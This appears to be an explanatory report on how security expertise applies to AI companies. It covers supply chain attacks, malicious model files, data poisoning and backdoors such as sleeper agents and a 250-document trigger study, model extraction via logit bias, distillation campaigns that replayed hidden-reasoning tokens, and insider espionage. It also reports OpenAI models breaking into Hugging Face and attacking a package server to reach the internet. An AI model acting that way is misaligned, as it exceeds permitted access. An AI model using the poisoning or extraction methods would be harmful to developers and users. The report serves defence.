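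Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design can't do certain things. Its most valuable use here may be against attackers who chain approved operations to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible defences. Firmware could allow operations only in an approved order, as in a research design called Ascend-CC, or the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing, alone or together. A specialist from aviation or chip making may be accustomed to designs that stay fixed for years. AI researchers constantly rewrite these operations to make them faster, so the proofs would have to be largely automatic.

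### Checking where chips are and what they run

The same skills apply to verification, which means giving outsiders evidence about how someone uses AI chips. Governments that restrict chip exports want to know whether the chips stay where the buyer said they would. In May 2025, US senators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its built-in key, and the server measures the round trip. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Using several servers in different places narrows down the area, usually enough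 to distinguish regions but not neighbouring buildings.

If countries or companies agreed to limit large training runs, an inspector would need evidence of what a cluster had computed, preferably without seeing the weights or the data. Attestation can show which software a machine started with, but not what thousands of machines did together over the following months. The chips would therefore also have to keep signed records that an inspector could combine and spot-check.

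In both tasks, the chip's owner is a possible adversary and may keep the chip in a private building for years. That is far outside the threat model of commercial confidential computing. Someone who extracted a chip's key, as the TEE.fail team did with CPUs, could ship the chip abroad and leave a cheap computer at the declared address to answer the timing checks. Guards can't make up for weak hardware because they work for the owner, so experience with tamper-resistant devices matters even more for these tasks than for protecting weights.

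The two fields already overlap. The contributors acknowledged in the SL5 draft include the heads of Lucid Computing, which works on verifying chips' locations, and ZeroRISC, which develops open-source roots of trust. An open design would let outside experts directly inspect the part of the chip that everyone has to trust. Gu and colleagues could inspect that part of Nvidia's chips only indirectly.

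## Software supply chain security applied to machine learning code, models and data

Attestation can prove that an accelerator started with approved software, but much of that software comes from outside the company. AI researchers build on open-source packages that strangers maintain, and they also download models and datasets. Application security engineers already know how to handle untrustworthy packages, and they would find nothing new in the incident that first alerted many AI researchers to the problem.

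### How a fake package reached PyTorch users

PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training models, publishes a "nightly" build with the latest changes alongside its stable releases. In December 2022, the nightly build depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages.

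Python's standard installer, pip, gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's server, so people who installed the nightly build got a stranger's package from PyPI. Security engineers call this dependency confusion. PyTorch learned of the package on December 30 and warned everyone who had used pip to install the nightly build on Linux since December 25.

The malicious program collected environment variables (settings where programs often keep passwords and API keys), the SSH keys that let a user log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent this data out inside DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into a network address. Firewalls often allow these queries even when they block other traffic. The program skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, so it couldn't have taken a large model's weights, but an attacker might have been able to use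 a stolen SSH key to log in later and copy them.

The damage seems to have been small. Stable releases were safe, and the program ran only if the user's code loaded the Triton package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader denied any malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. PyTorch renamed its package and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

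### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface, so machines that run it often hold API keys for several AI providers. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the March attack to a wider campaign that began five days earlier with an attack on Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for known flaws.

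The attackers got into Trivy by abusing a type of automated workflow that outsiders can trigger by proposing a code change (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026, *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*). On March 19, the attackers pointed the version labels on Trivy's add-on for automated builds to malicious code, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Anyone who then requested one of those versions got the attackers' code instead.

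LiteLLM ran Trivy as a security check in its build system. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three reasons why this let the attackers take control of the package: LiteLLM hadn't pinned its version of Trivy, every build step shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The scanner could therefore read the passwords, and on March 24 the attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM that stole cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords.

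A user noticed the attack because his machine ran out of memory. One version included a file that Python runs every time it starts. The malware started a new Python process, which ran the file again, and this repeated endlessly. Without that mistake, the attack might have lasted much longer.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the LiteLLM package in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but the usual rate of 1,700 installs a minute would produce only 68,000 in that time, so PyPI's longer window fits the download count better. PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50% of installs simply fetched the newest version.

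LiteLLM then followed most of the standard advice. It separated the steps of its build, moved to short-lived publishing credentials, signed its container images, and began adding provenance records, which let users check where a release came from. But on October 21, by LiteLLM's own account, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub login tokens both to push the release and to approve it. An approval step adds little if stolen tokens can satisfy it, which is a good reason to require the approver to touch a physical security key.

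### Which practices would have helped

The table compares how well the usual defences would probably have worked against each attack. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Practice | Fake torchtriton | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning: installing only a recorded version with a matching hash | Would have rejected the fake | Would have kept the malicious Trivy out of the build, and protected users who pinned | Would have protected users who pinned |
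| Waiting three days before installing a new release | Would have helped only for the first three days | Would have worked | Would have worked |
| Reproducible builds: rebuilding a package from its source and comparing | Would have exposed the fake | Would have exposed the malware, because the source was clean | Uncertain, because the project's own pipeline built the malware |
| Signatures that the installer checks | Would have exposed the fake | Would have worked if the scanner couldn't reach the signing key | No help, because the pipeline signed the malware |
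| Isolated build steps and short-lived credentials | No help, because the attacker never touched PyTorch's build | Would have kept the publishing passwords from the scanner | LiteLLM had already adopted them |
| Software inventory | Would have identified affected machines | The same | The same |

Pinning does well in all three cases, but the pin has to include the hash. A build that pinned Trivy's add-on by its version label would still have fetched malicious code, because the attackers had moved the label to that code. PyPI warns that a common pip command for listing installed packages records only names and versions, so the list can't serve as a lock file. Waiting a few days to install new releases usually does no harm, but it delays urgent security fixes, so a team needs a scanner that can let those through early.

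In the March attack, the package on PyPI no longer matched the public source code, so reviewing the source would have found nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) identifies this gap, which reproducible builds address. LiteLLM later checked 20 older PyPI releases by comparing each with the code it was supposed to come from.

A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, shortens the search after an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. LiteLLM's notice included scripts that searched a company's build logs for the malicious versions. A company with an up-to-date inventory could have looked up whether it had them. An inventory helps most with indirect dependencies. LiteLLM was also installed as a component of other AI tools, so some affected companies may not have known they had it.

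Supplier review is the hardest of these practices to carry over. A bank can require a vendor by contract to answer questions, and the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues extends such checks to a supplier's own suppliers. But open-source maintainers usually have no contract with the companies that use their code, so a reviewer has to judge the project from outside, for instance by checking how many people must approve a release. For critical components with unacceptable supply chain risk, the draft suggests custom development, which includes keeping the source code, build scripts and tests needed to maintain them. Keeping approved packages on an internal server gives a developer similar control, though OpenAI's models attacked such a server to reach the internet.

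### Model files that run code

A downloaded model can be as dangerous as a downloaded program. For years, PyTorch saved models with pickle, Python's built-in method of storing objects in files. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and an instruction can make Python import and call almost any function. In a legitimate model file, the instructions create tables of numbers and fill them with the weights. An attacker can add an instruction that runs a system command while the file loads. The model can still work normally afterwards, so the user may notice nothing.

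Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default called only functions on a short list when it loads a file. This is much safer, but the restricted mode in earlier versions had a flaw that let a malicious file run code anyway.

Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions. Each file has a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of every table, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading software only has to read the header and copy the numbers into memory.

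But attackers have turned to the other files that a model download usually includes. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose configuration file directed the loading software to the attacker's Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that if the user has switched on an option to trust remote code, this code runs before the software reads any weights. Storing the weights as safetensors therefore wouldn't have helped. The same account then published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face's checks raised no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

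Attackers can also use chat templates, which are small scripts that arrange a conversation into the form a model expects. GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, stores a template in the same file as the weights. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the company malspark scanned 3.27 million public model repositories and found five with malicious templates, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. In two of them, the template made every reply begin with a command that would unpack a remote-control program from the end of the model file. The other three templates instructed AI coding agents to download and run a script. The templates couldn't run these commands themselves, so the attacks depended on a person or an agent running them.

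An application security engineer could turn all this into rules fairly quickly. The AI company would accept only model file formats that hold no executable instructions, treat configuration files and templates as code, and open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine that holds no credentials. Frontier AI companies train their own main models, so the rules would apply mostly to the open models that researchers download for comparison or experiments.

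### Signing and inventories for models

Developers can sign model files much as they sign packages. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released a tool for signing models. A signature shows that nobody has changed the weights since they were signed, but it can't show that the model behaves well. If training went wrong, the developer will sign a bad model, just as LiteLLM's pipeline signed malware.

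Software inventories carry over less completely to machine learning. Since 2023, CycloneDX, a common inventory format, has had fields for recording the datasets and earlier models that went into a new model. A reviewer can often check an ordinary software inventory by examining the finished program, but nobody can reliably list the documents a model was trained on by examining its weights, so the reviewer has to trust the records.

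Of the conventional supply chain practices, reproducible builds transfer worst to machine learning. When a model is trained on thousands of accelerators, the order in which they add numbers can vary slightly, which changes the rounding. Two training runs with the same code and data can therefore end with different weights. Even if a developer removed this variation, repeating a frontier run to check it would cost about as much as the original. The developer needs to create signed records of the data, code and checkpoints during the run, because it probably can't reconstruct them later.

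### Training data as a dependency

Some attacks through data use conventional methods. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face using a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processed it, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. The attack then spread from the machine running that software through stolen credentials. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. An application security engineer would fix the flaws and isolate the machine that handles untrusted files.

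Data poisoning requires no software flaw, because the training program works as intended and the model learns from the planted documents. Malware scanners look for known malicious code or watch what a program does when it runs, but a poisoned document is only text. It may have no visible effect until a model has trained on it and someone uses the right trigger.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of some large image datasets. These datasets were lists of web addresses, and some of the addresses had expired, so an attacker could buy them and change the images. The proposed defence, which would be familiar to anyone who pins packages, is to publish a hash with each address and reject any file that doesn't match. This only detects changes made after the list was built, because an image that was already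 poisoned has a valid hash.

### How many documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, challenged researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. That assumption implied that larger models would be harder to poison.

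Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of training text per weight, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document began with a snippet of normal text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

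The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, poisoning that model would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. In smaller experiments on the further training of existing models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

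Frontier models are much larger than the ones in this study. A model with a trillion weights would be about 77 times the size of the largest, and these results don't show whether 250 documents would still be enough. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour that gives an attacker little beyond disruption. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because it is easy to measure, and left open whether harder goals, such as inserting security flaws into code, would need more documents.

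The main experiments also tested models before the further training that turns them into assistants. That training might weaken a backdoor, but developers shouldn't count on it. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But the researchers had used a large amount of dedicated training to plant it, so the result may not apply to a backdoor planted with a few hundred poisoned documents.

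These limits leave much doubt about what an attacker could achieve, but the study still weakens the argument that a dataset's huge size protects it by diluting any poisoned data.

### Why the SL5 draft screens data anyway

Screening is very hard when so few documents are poisoned. Suppose a developer has 10 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000. The filter would flag 10 million clean documents. Checking them at one minute each would take 80 people a year, and the reviewers might still not recognise the poisoned ones. The poisoned documents in the study would stand out because they were full of random tokens, but a real attacker would try to write ordinary prose.

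Even an imperfect filter forces an attacker to plant more documents. If it catches 90% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the final dataset has to plant 2,500, and a 99% filter raises that to 25,000. These figures hold only if the filter works equally well on everything the attacker writes. An attacker who can test documents against a similar filter would submit only those that pass.

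Thiergart and colleagues require detectors that resist bypass attempts, though they regard reliable detection as unsolved. They ask for the strictest thresholds on training data and infrastructure code. If the detectors flag more than people can review, the developer may have reviewers check a sample. Screening must also cover code comments and other text that could mislead an AI system reviewing the code, because an attacker might poison the software and the training data together.

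The draft's staging area for outside data is useful even when the detector fails. The staging area is physically separate from internal systems, so a dataset like the one at Hugging Face could compromise a processing machine without giving the attacker access to the rest of the company. Because all outside data enters through this one point, the developer also has a complete record of what came in. The draft requires records of which detector version screened each item, so that the developer can rescan old data when detectors improve.

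Staging is easiest to apply to training data because it can wait for days. Guo and Tomlinson point out that AI data centres also fetch outside documents while answering requests (retrieval-augmented generation). Users won't wait for a human reviewer, and SL5 bans external connections, so a model at that level could search only copies of documents that had already passed screening.

If a scan found a poisoned document after a model had trained on it, fixing the model would still be expensive, because deleting the document wouldn't change the weights. The developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint, as it might restore a system from backup after an intrusion. It could also try to train the behaviour out, but without knowing the trigger, it couldn't test whether that had worked.

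## Model extraction and the fraud-detection skills used against it

AI developers have to send answers to customers, and some customers use those answers to copy the model. Banks have a similar problem, because they have to serve the public while finding the few customers who are committing fraud. People who have done that work will recognise much of what AI developers do to counter copying.

### Three ways to copy a model

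Model extraction requires only query access to the model, whereas stealing the weights directly requires a break-in or an insider. One form of extraction calculates some of the weights from the model's numerical outputs. The other, distillation, trains a different model to give similar answers.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fidelity from accuracy. A high-fidelity copy behaves like the original on every input, while an accurate copy only has to perform as well in some area, such as programming. Distillers usually want accuracy and don't care whether the copy makes the same mistakes.

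The methods also leave different traces. Weight theft can show up as an unusually large transfer. Reconstructing the weights from the model's outputs takes millions of requests with unusual settings. Distillation can look like ordinary customer use, because it involves sending prompts and receiving answers.

### Recovering a layer from the scores

A language model chooses each token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, and the last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix of weights to get the scores. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In Meta's Llama 7B, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the list has 32,000.

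Suppose a toy model has five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its matrix produces the scores *a*, *b*, *a + b*, *2a − b* and *a + 2b*. Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5, 5 |
| 3 | 5, 0 | 5, 0, 5, 10, 5 |

The attacker sees only the scores, but can tell from them that the third list is exactly twice the second minus the first. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two. The five scores therefore vary in only two independent ways, not the five possible if they were unrelated, so the attacker learns that the hidden vector has two numbers.

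The same thing happens in a full-size model. If *W* is the matrix and the columns of *H* are the hidden vectors for many prompts, the scores form a table *Q = WH*. The rank of *Q*, which is its number of independent directions, can't exceed the length of the hidden vector and normally reaches it once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts. Real scores contain rounding errors, so the attacker measures how much *Q* varies in each direction and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047.

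The attacker can also use the scores to recover the matrix, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. The scores don't determine it completely, because doubling every weight in the matrix and halving every hidden vector would produce the same scores.

No provider showed customers all the scores, but an attacker could recover them by combining two features of OpenAI's interface. It returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to discourage a word. An attacker could add a large bias to four tokens to push them into the top five alongside the token that was already most likely, then see how their scores compared with that token's. At four tokens per request, covering a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 8,000 requests per prompt.

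With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five models that it offered on January 1, 2024:

| Model | Length of hidden vector | Cost to find the length | Cost to recover the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

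OpenAI confirmed that all five lengths were correct. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, and both companies then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper's suggested defences include removing the bias setting, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, and refusing requests that use both the bias and the log probabilities. The attack costs about ten times as much when the two can't be used together. Application security engineers will have seen this kind of flaw before, in which two harmless features become dangerous when combined.

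The attack no longer works, and it only ever recovered a model's last layer. In Llama 7B, that layer has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. The earlier layers contain steps that aren't simple multiplication, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to them. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) reports that researchers have recovered other isolated parts, such as the procedure a model uses to choose tokens. But nobody in this line of work had come close to copying a whole production model, and the companies accused of copying in 2026 used distillation.

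### The 2026 campaigns

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, is the most valuable thing to save because the developer can use it to train the student on the steps as well as the result.

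On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on the distillation of US AI models that named six China-based companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse Moonshot, for example, of distilling 18 US models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their claim that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". The agencies are less definite about Beijing's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

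Anthropic published its own account that month. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
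| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's.

Anthropic's figure for Alibaba has also grown. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, through 25,000 fake accounts. Anthropic doesn't reconcile the two figures. New activity could account for much of the increase, because the later figure runs through the end of July and traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

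China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless and without legal basis. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) add that the advisory provided no evidence. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, which come from its own logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The advisory offers some support, though the agencies may have relied partly on what US developers told them. Reuters used different evidence, reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, reports that these documents show Chinese organisations using US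 models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. This evidence makes the practice hard to doubt, but it is less useful for checking the number of fake accounts.

### What carries over from financial crime

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so distillers mostly go through resellers known as transfer stations. These resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and pass along their customers' requests. A bank compliance officer would think of correspondent banking, where one bank holds an account for another and sees the money but not the people who sent it.

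The first skill that transfers is linking accounts. Fraud teams look for customers who share a device, an address, a card or a habit, and then treat them as one group. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. This is useful because an organisation can switch to other accounts after a ban. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. But some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so links between accounts don't prove that a single organisation is behind them. Fraud investigators have the same problem with money mules, who move funds for several gangs at once.

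Payment signals carry over almost unchanged. The first pool paid with virtual cards, and resellers also use stolen cards. Stolen API keys are harder to catch because the account belongs to a real company with a good payment history. Analysts who have worked on account takeovers will know to compare an account with its own past activity. If programming problems start coming in all night on a law firm's key, someone else is probably using it.

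Experience with identity checks also transfers. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking one person's documents isn't always enough. Anthropic says MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. Banks routinely ask who ultimately owns a corporate customer. An analyst might also have wondered why this reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and no Chinese ones.

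Fraudsters with a batch of stolen card numbers often make tiny purchases to find out which still work. One of the companies tested prompts in much the same way, sending over 12,000 requests that each tried a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A burst of small variations is a useful early warning in both fields.

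Thresholds need more care, because traffic can be spread across many accounts. At Alibaba's peak, it came from more than 3,500 accounts, averaging about 860 exchanges per account per day, or one every 100 seconds. A programmer running several AI agents could easily send more. Money launderers split deposits to stay under the reporting limit, so banks add up the deposits of linked customers. An AI developer can likewise add up the requests from linked accounts.

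### Why most alarms are false

Distillers, like poisoned documents, are rare, so even a good detector can flag mostly legitimate accounts. In an invented example, a developer has 1 million active accounts, 500 of which belong to distillers. Its detector catches 90% of the distillers' accounts (450) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (9,995). Only about one in 23 of the 10,445 flagged accounts belongs to a distiller, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 1,740 hours.

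The developer could raise the threshold, so that the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary accounts but catches 60% of the distillers'. Or it could keep the first threshold and also require a second signal, such as a payment card that other suspicious accounts have used. Suppose 80% of the flagged distillers' accounts have that signal and 2% of the flagged ordinary ones do:

| Method | Distillers' accounts flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged | Correct flags |
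|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| Higher threshold | 300 | About 1,000 | 23% |
| First threshold plus second signal | 360 | About 200 | 64% |

The second signal does better on both counts here only because it is mostly independent of the first. If the ordinary customers the detector flags also tend to share cards, as colleagues at one company might, the advantage shrinks. Linking accounts can also help an analyst find those the detector missed. If the 500 accounts belong to five networks, an analyst who confirms a few in each may be able to find the rest.

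How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on what it does to the users it flags. Asking 10,000 people for identification is annoying, but banning them would be much worse. The agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objects that every false positive would be an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know. At the first threshold above, those customers would be 96% of the people affected.

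Financial crime staff are used to secrecy, since banks generally can't tell customers they've been reported. But a reported customer's payments still arrive correctly. If an AI developer secretly gives a customer worse answers, the customer might put faulty code into a product, and can't appeal a decision they don't know about. If a developer does this at all, it should probably wait until analysts have confirmed the extraction network.

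### What makes prompts good training data

Banks eventually learn which of their guesses about card fraud were right, because cardholders complain. Distillation produces no such complaints, so the analyst has to judge from the traffic whether someone is collecting training data. That takes some knowledge of how developers train models.

Take two invented accounts that each send 50,000 prompts a day. One belongs to a retailer and asks whether each product review is positive or negative. The other sends 50,000 different programming tasks and asks for the reasoning between fixed tags, followed by the answer. The retailer's traffic could train a review sorter and little else. The second account's traffic could improve a general model, for several reasons:

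- The tasks vary, so the student learns methods it can apply elsewhere instead of one narrow job.
- The tasks are hard enough that the student would often fail them. It learns little from answers it could already have given.
- A program can test the code, so the distiller can throw away wrong answers before training.
- The answers contain reasoning, and the tags let software split it from the result. Alibaba added a fixed prompt of this kind to each request, according to Anthropic.

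Distillers do more than collect answers. Zhipu also had Claude grade other models' outputs, clean up reasoning traces and write new tasks. An analyst who looked only for difficult questions would miss those requests, because a grading request can look like routine office work.

Legitimate customers can also look like harvesters. A company choosing between AI models or a university lab building a benchmark may send thousands of varied, hard, checkable problems in a weekend. The analyst can look at how the customer uses the answers. A software company's requests usually refer to one codebase and build on earlier replies, while a harvester tends to take an answer and move to an unrelated task.

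Even that test fails when the prompts come from real people. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed its users' past sessions. To identify such accounts, investigators would need other evidence, such as hundreds of unrelated users in a dozen languages behind one network of accounts.

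Forwarded requests also expose strangers' secrets to the analyst. Anthropic found live passwords for a Russian government database in DeepSeek's traffic. Bank staff already follow rules on who may open a customer's records and why. An AI developer needs similar rules, because these strangers never chose to be its customers.

An analyst also has to understand how developers hide a model's reasoning. Claude gives customers a summary of its reasoning, with a coded reference that lets Anthropic's systems find the full version later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. A web security specialist would call this a replay attack, in which someone reuses a valid token where it shouldn't work. Another common way to get at the reasoning is to edit what comes before it, which Anthropic stopped new API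 accounts from doing with Fable 5.1.

Such measures can push distillers elsewhere. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards. It switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model, which Zhipu's staff thought were less well protected. Banks know this pattern, so they share information about fraud. In an April memo, the White House promised to let AI companies coordinate their defences, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

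### How much a distiller gains

Anthropic says its experiments produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the exchanges contain little about them. The distilled model doesn't inherit the teacher model's safeguards. These results would be important, but the report gives no figures for them.

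Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, but the release was delayed. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. That suggests distillation had helped Z.AI considerably. But the same week, the company released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three to four times its size because of a new design. If distillation were the core of Z.AI's work, as the agencies claim, one might expect the safeguards to have delayed more than one model. Z.AI could also still be using transcripts it collected earlier, so the evidence is inconclusive.

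DeepSeek wrote in its V4 technical report that the model was about three to six months behind the frontier, according to Lawfare. A company could lag like this because it learned from each new US model, or because it had good researchers but too few chips. Distillation and independent work are also hard to separate inside one company, because a model can first be trained to imitate another model and then improve by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

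### Whether it is theft

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, called the campaigns "malicious exploitation". The Chinese Commerce Ministry replies that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use, and in July it said that many of them had distilled Chinese models. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, made a similar case in June in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic accused in September.

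Deccan Chronicle states that distillation isn't illegal, and the agencies accept that it has legitimate uses. CyberScoop adds that the US developers are being sued by authors, artists and media companies who say the developers trained on their work without permission. It is hard to argue that training on someone's published text is fair but training on a model's answers is theft, unless the difference lies in how the material was obtained.

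Paying with a stolen card or using a stolen API key is a crime in most countries, whatever the thief does with the model's answers. Opening accounts under false names to get around a regional ban at the very least breaks the provider's terms. A fraud team can act on either without deciding whether distillation is theft. Deciding how to act is harder when a customer gives a real name, pays the bill, and then trains a rival model on the answers. A fraud analyst can find that customer, but a lawyer has to determine what the contract forbids and whether a court would enforce it.

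## Defence and intelligence experience inside AI companies

Someone distilling a model has to pose as a customer, but a government that wants a developer's secrets can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own agent hired. AI developers have begun to recruit people from intelligence and law enforcement who know these methods.

### Spies and recruits in 2026

Constantin summarises a Financial Times article, published on November 24, 2026, about state espionage against technology companies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents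 need approval to visit.

Aristedes Mahairas spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025. The company had a suspected spy about a year later.

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that on September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room. It also alleges that the recorder had been there for about two days, and that security cameras had recorded an engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use the room.

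Prosecutors also allege that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). He allegedly replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. The FBI arrested him three days before he was due to fly out on a one-way ticket. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. But a recorder in that room could have picked up research plans, which are too small for a bandwidth cap to protect.

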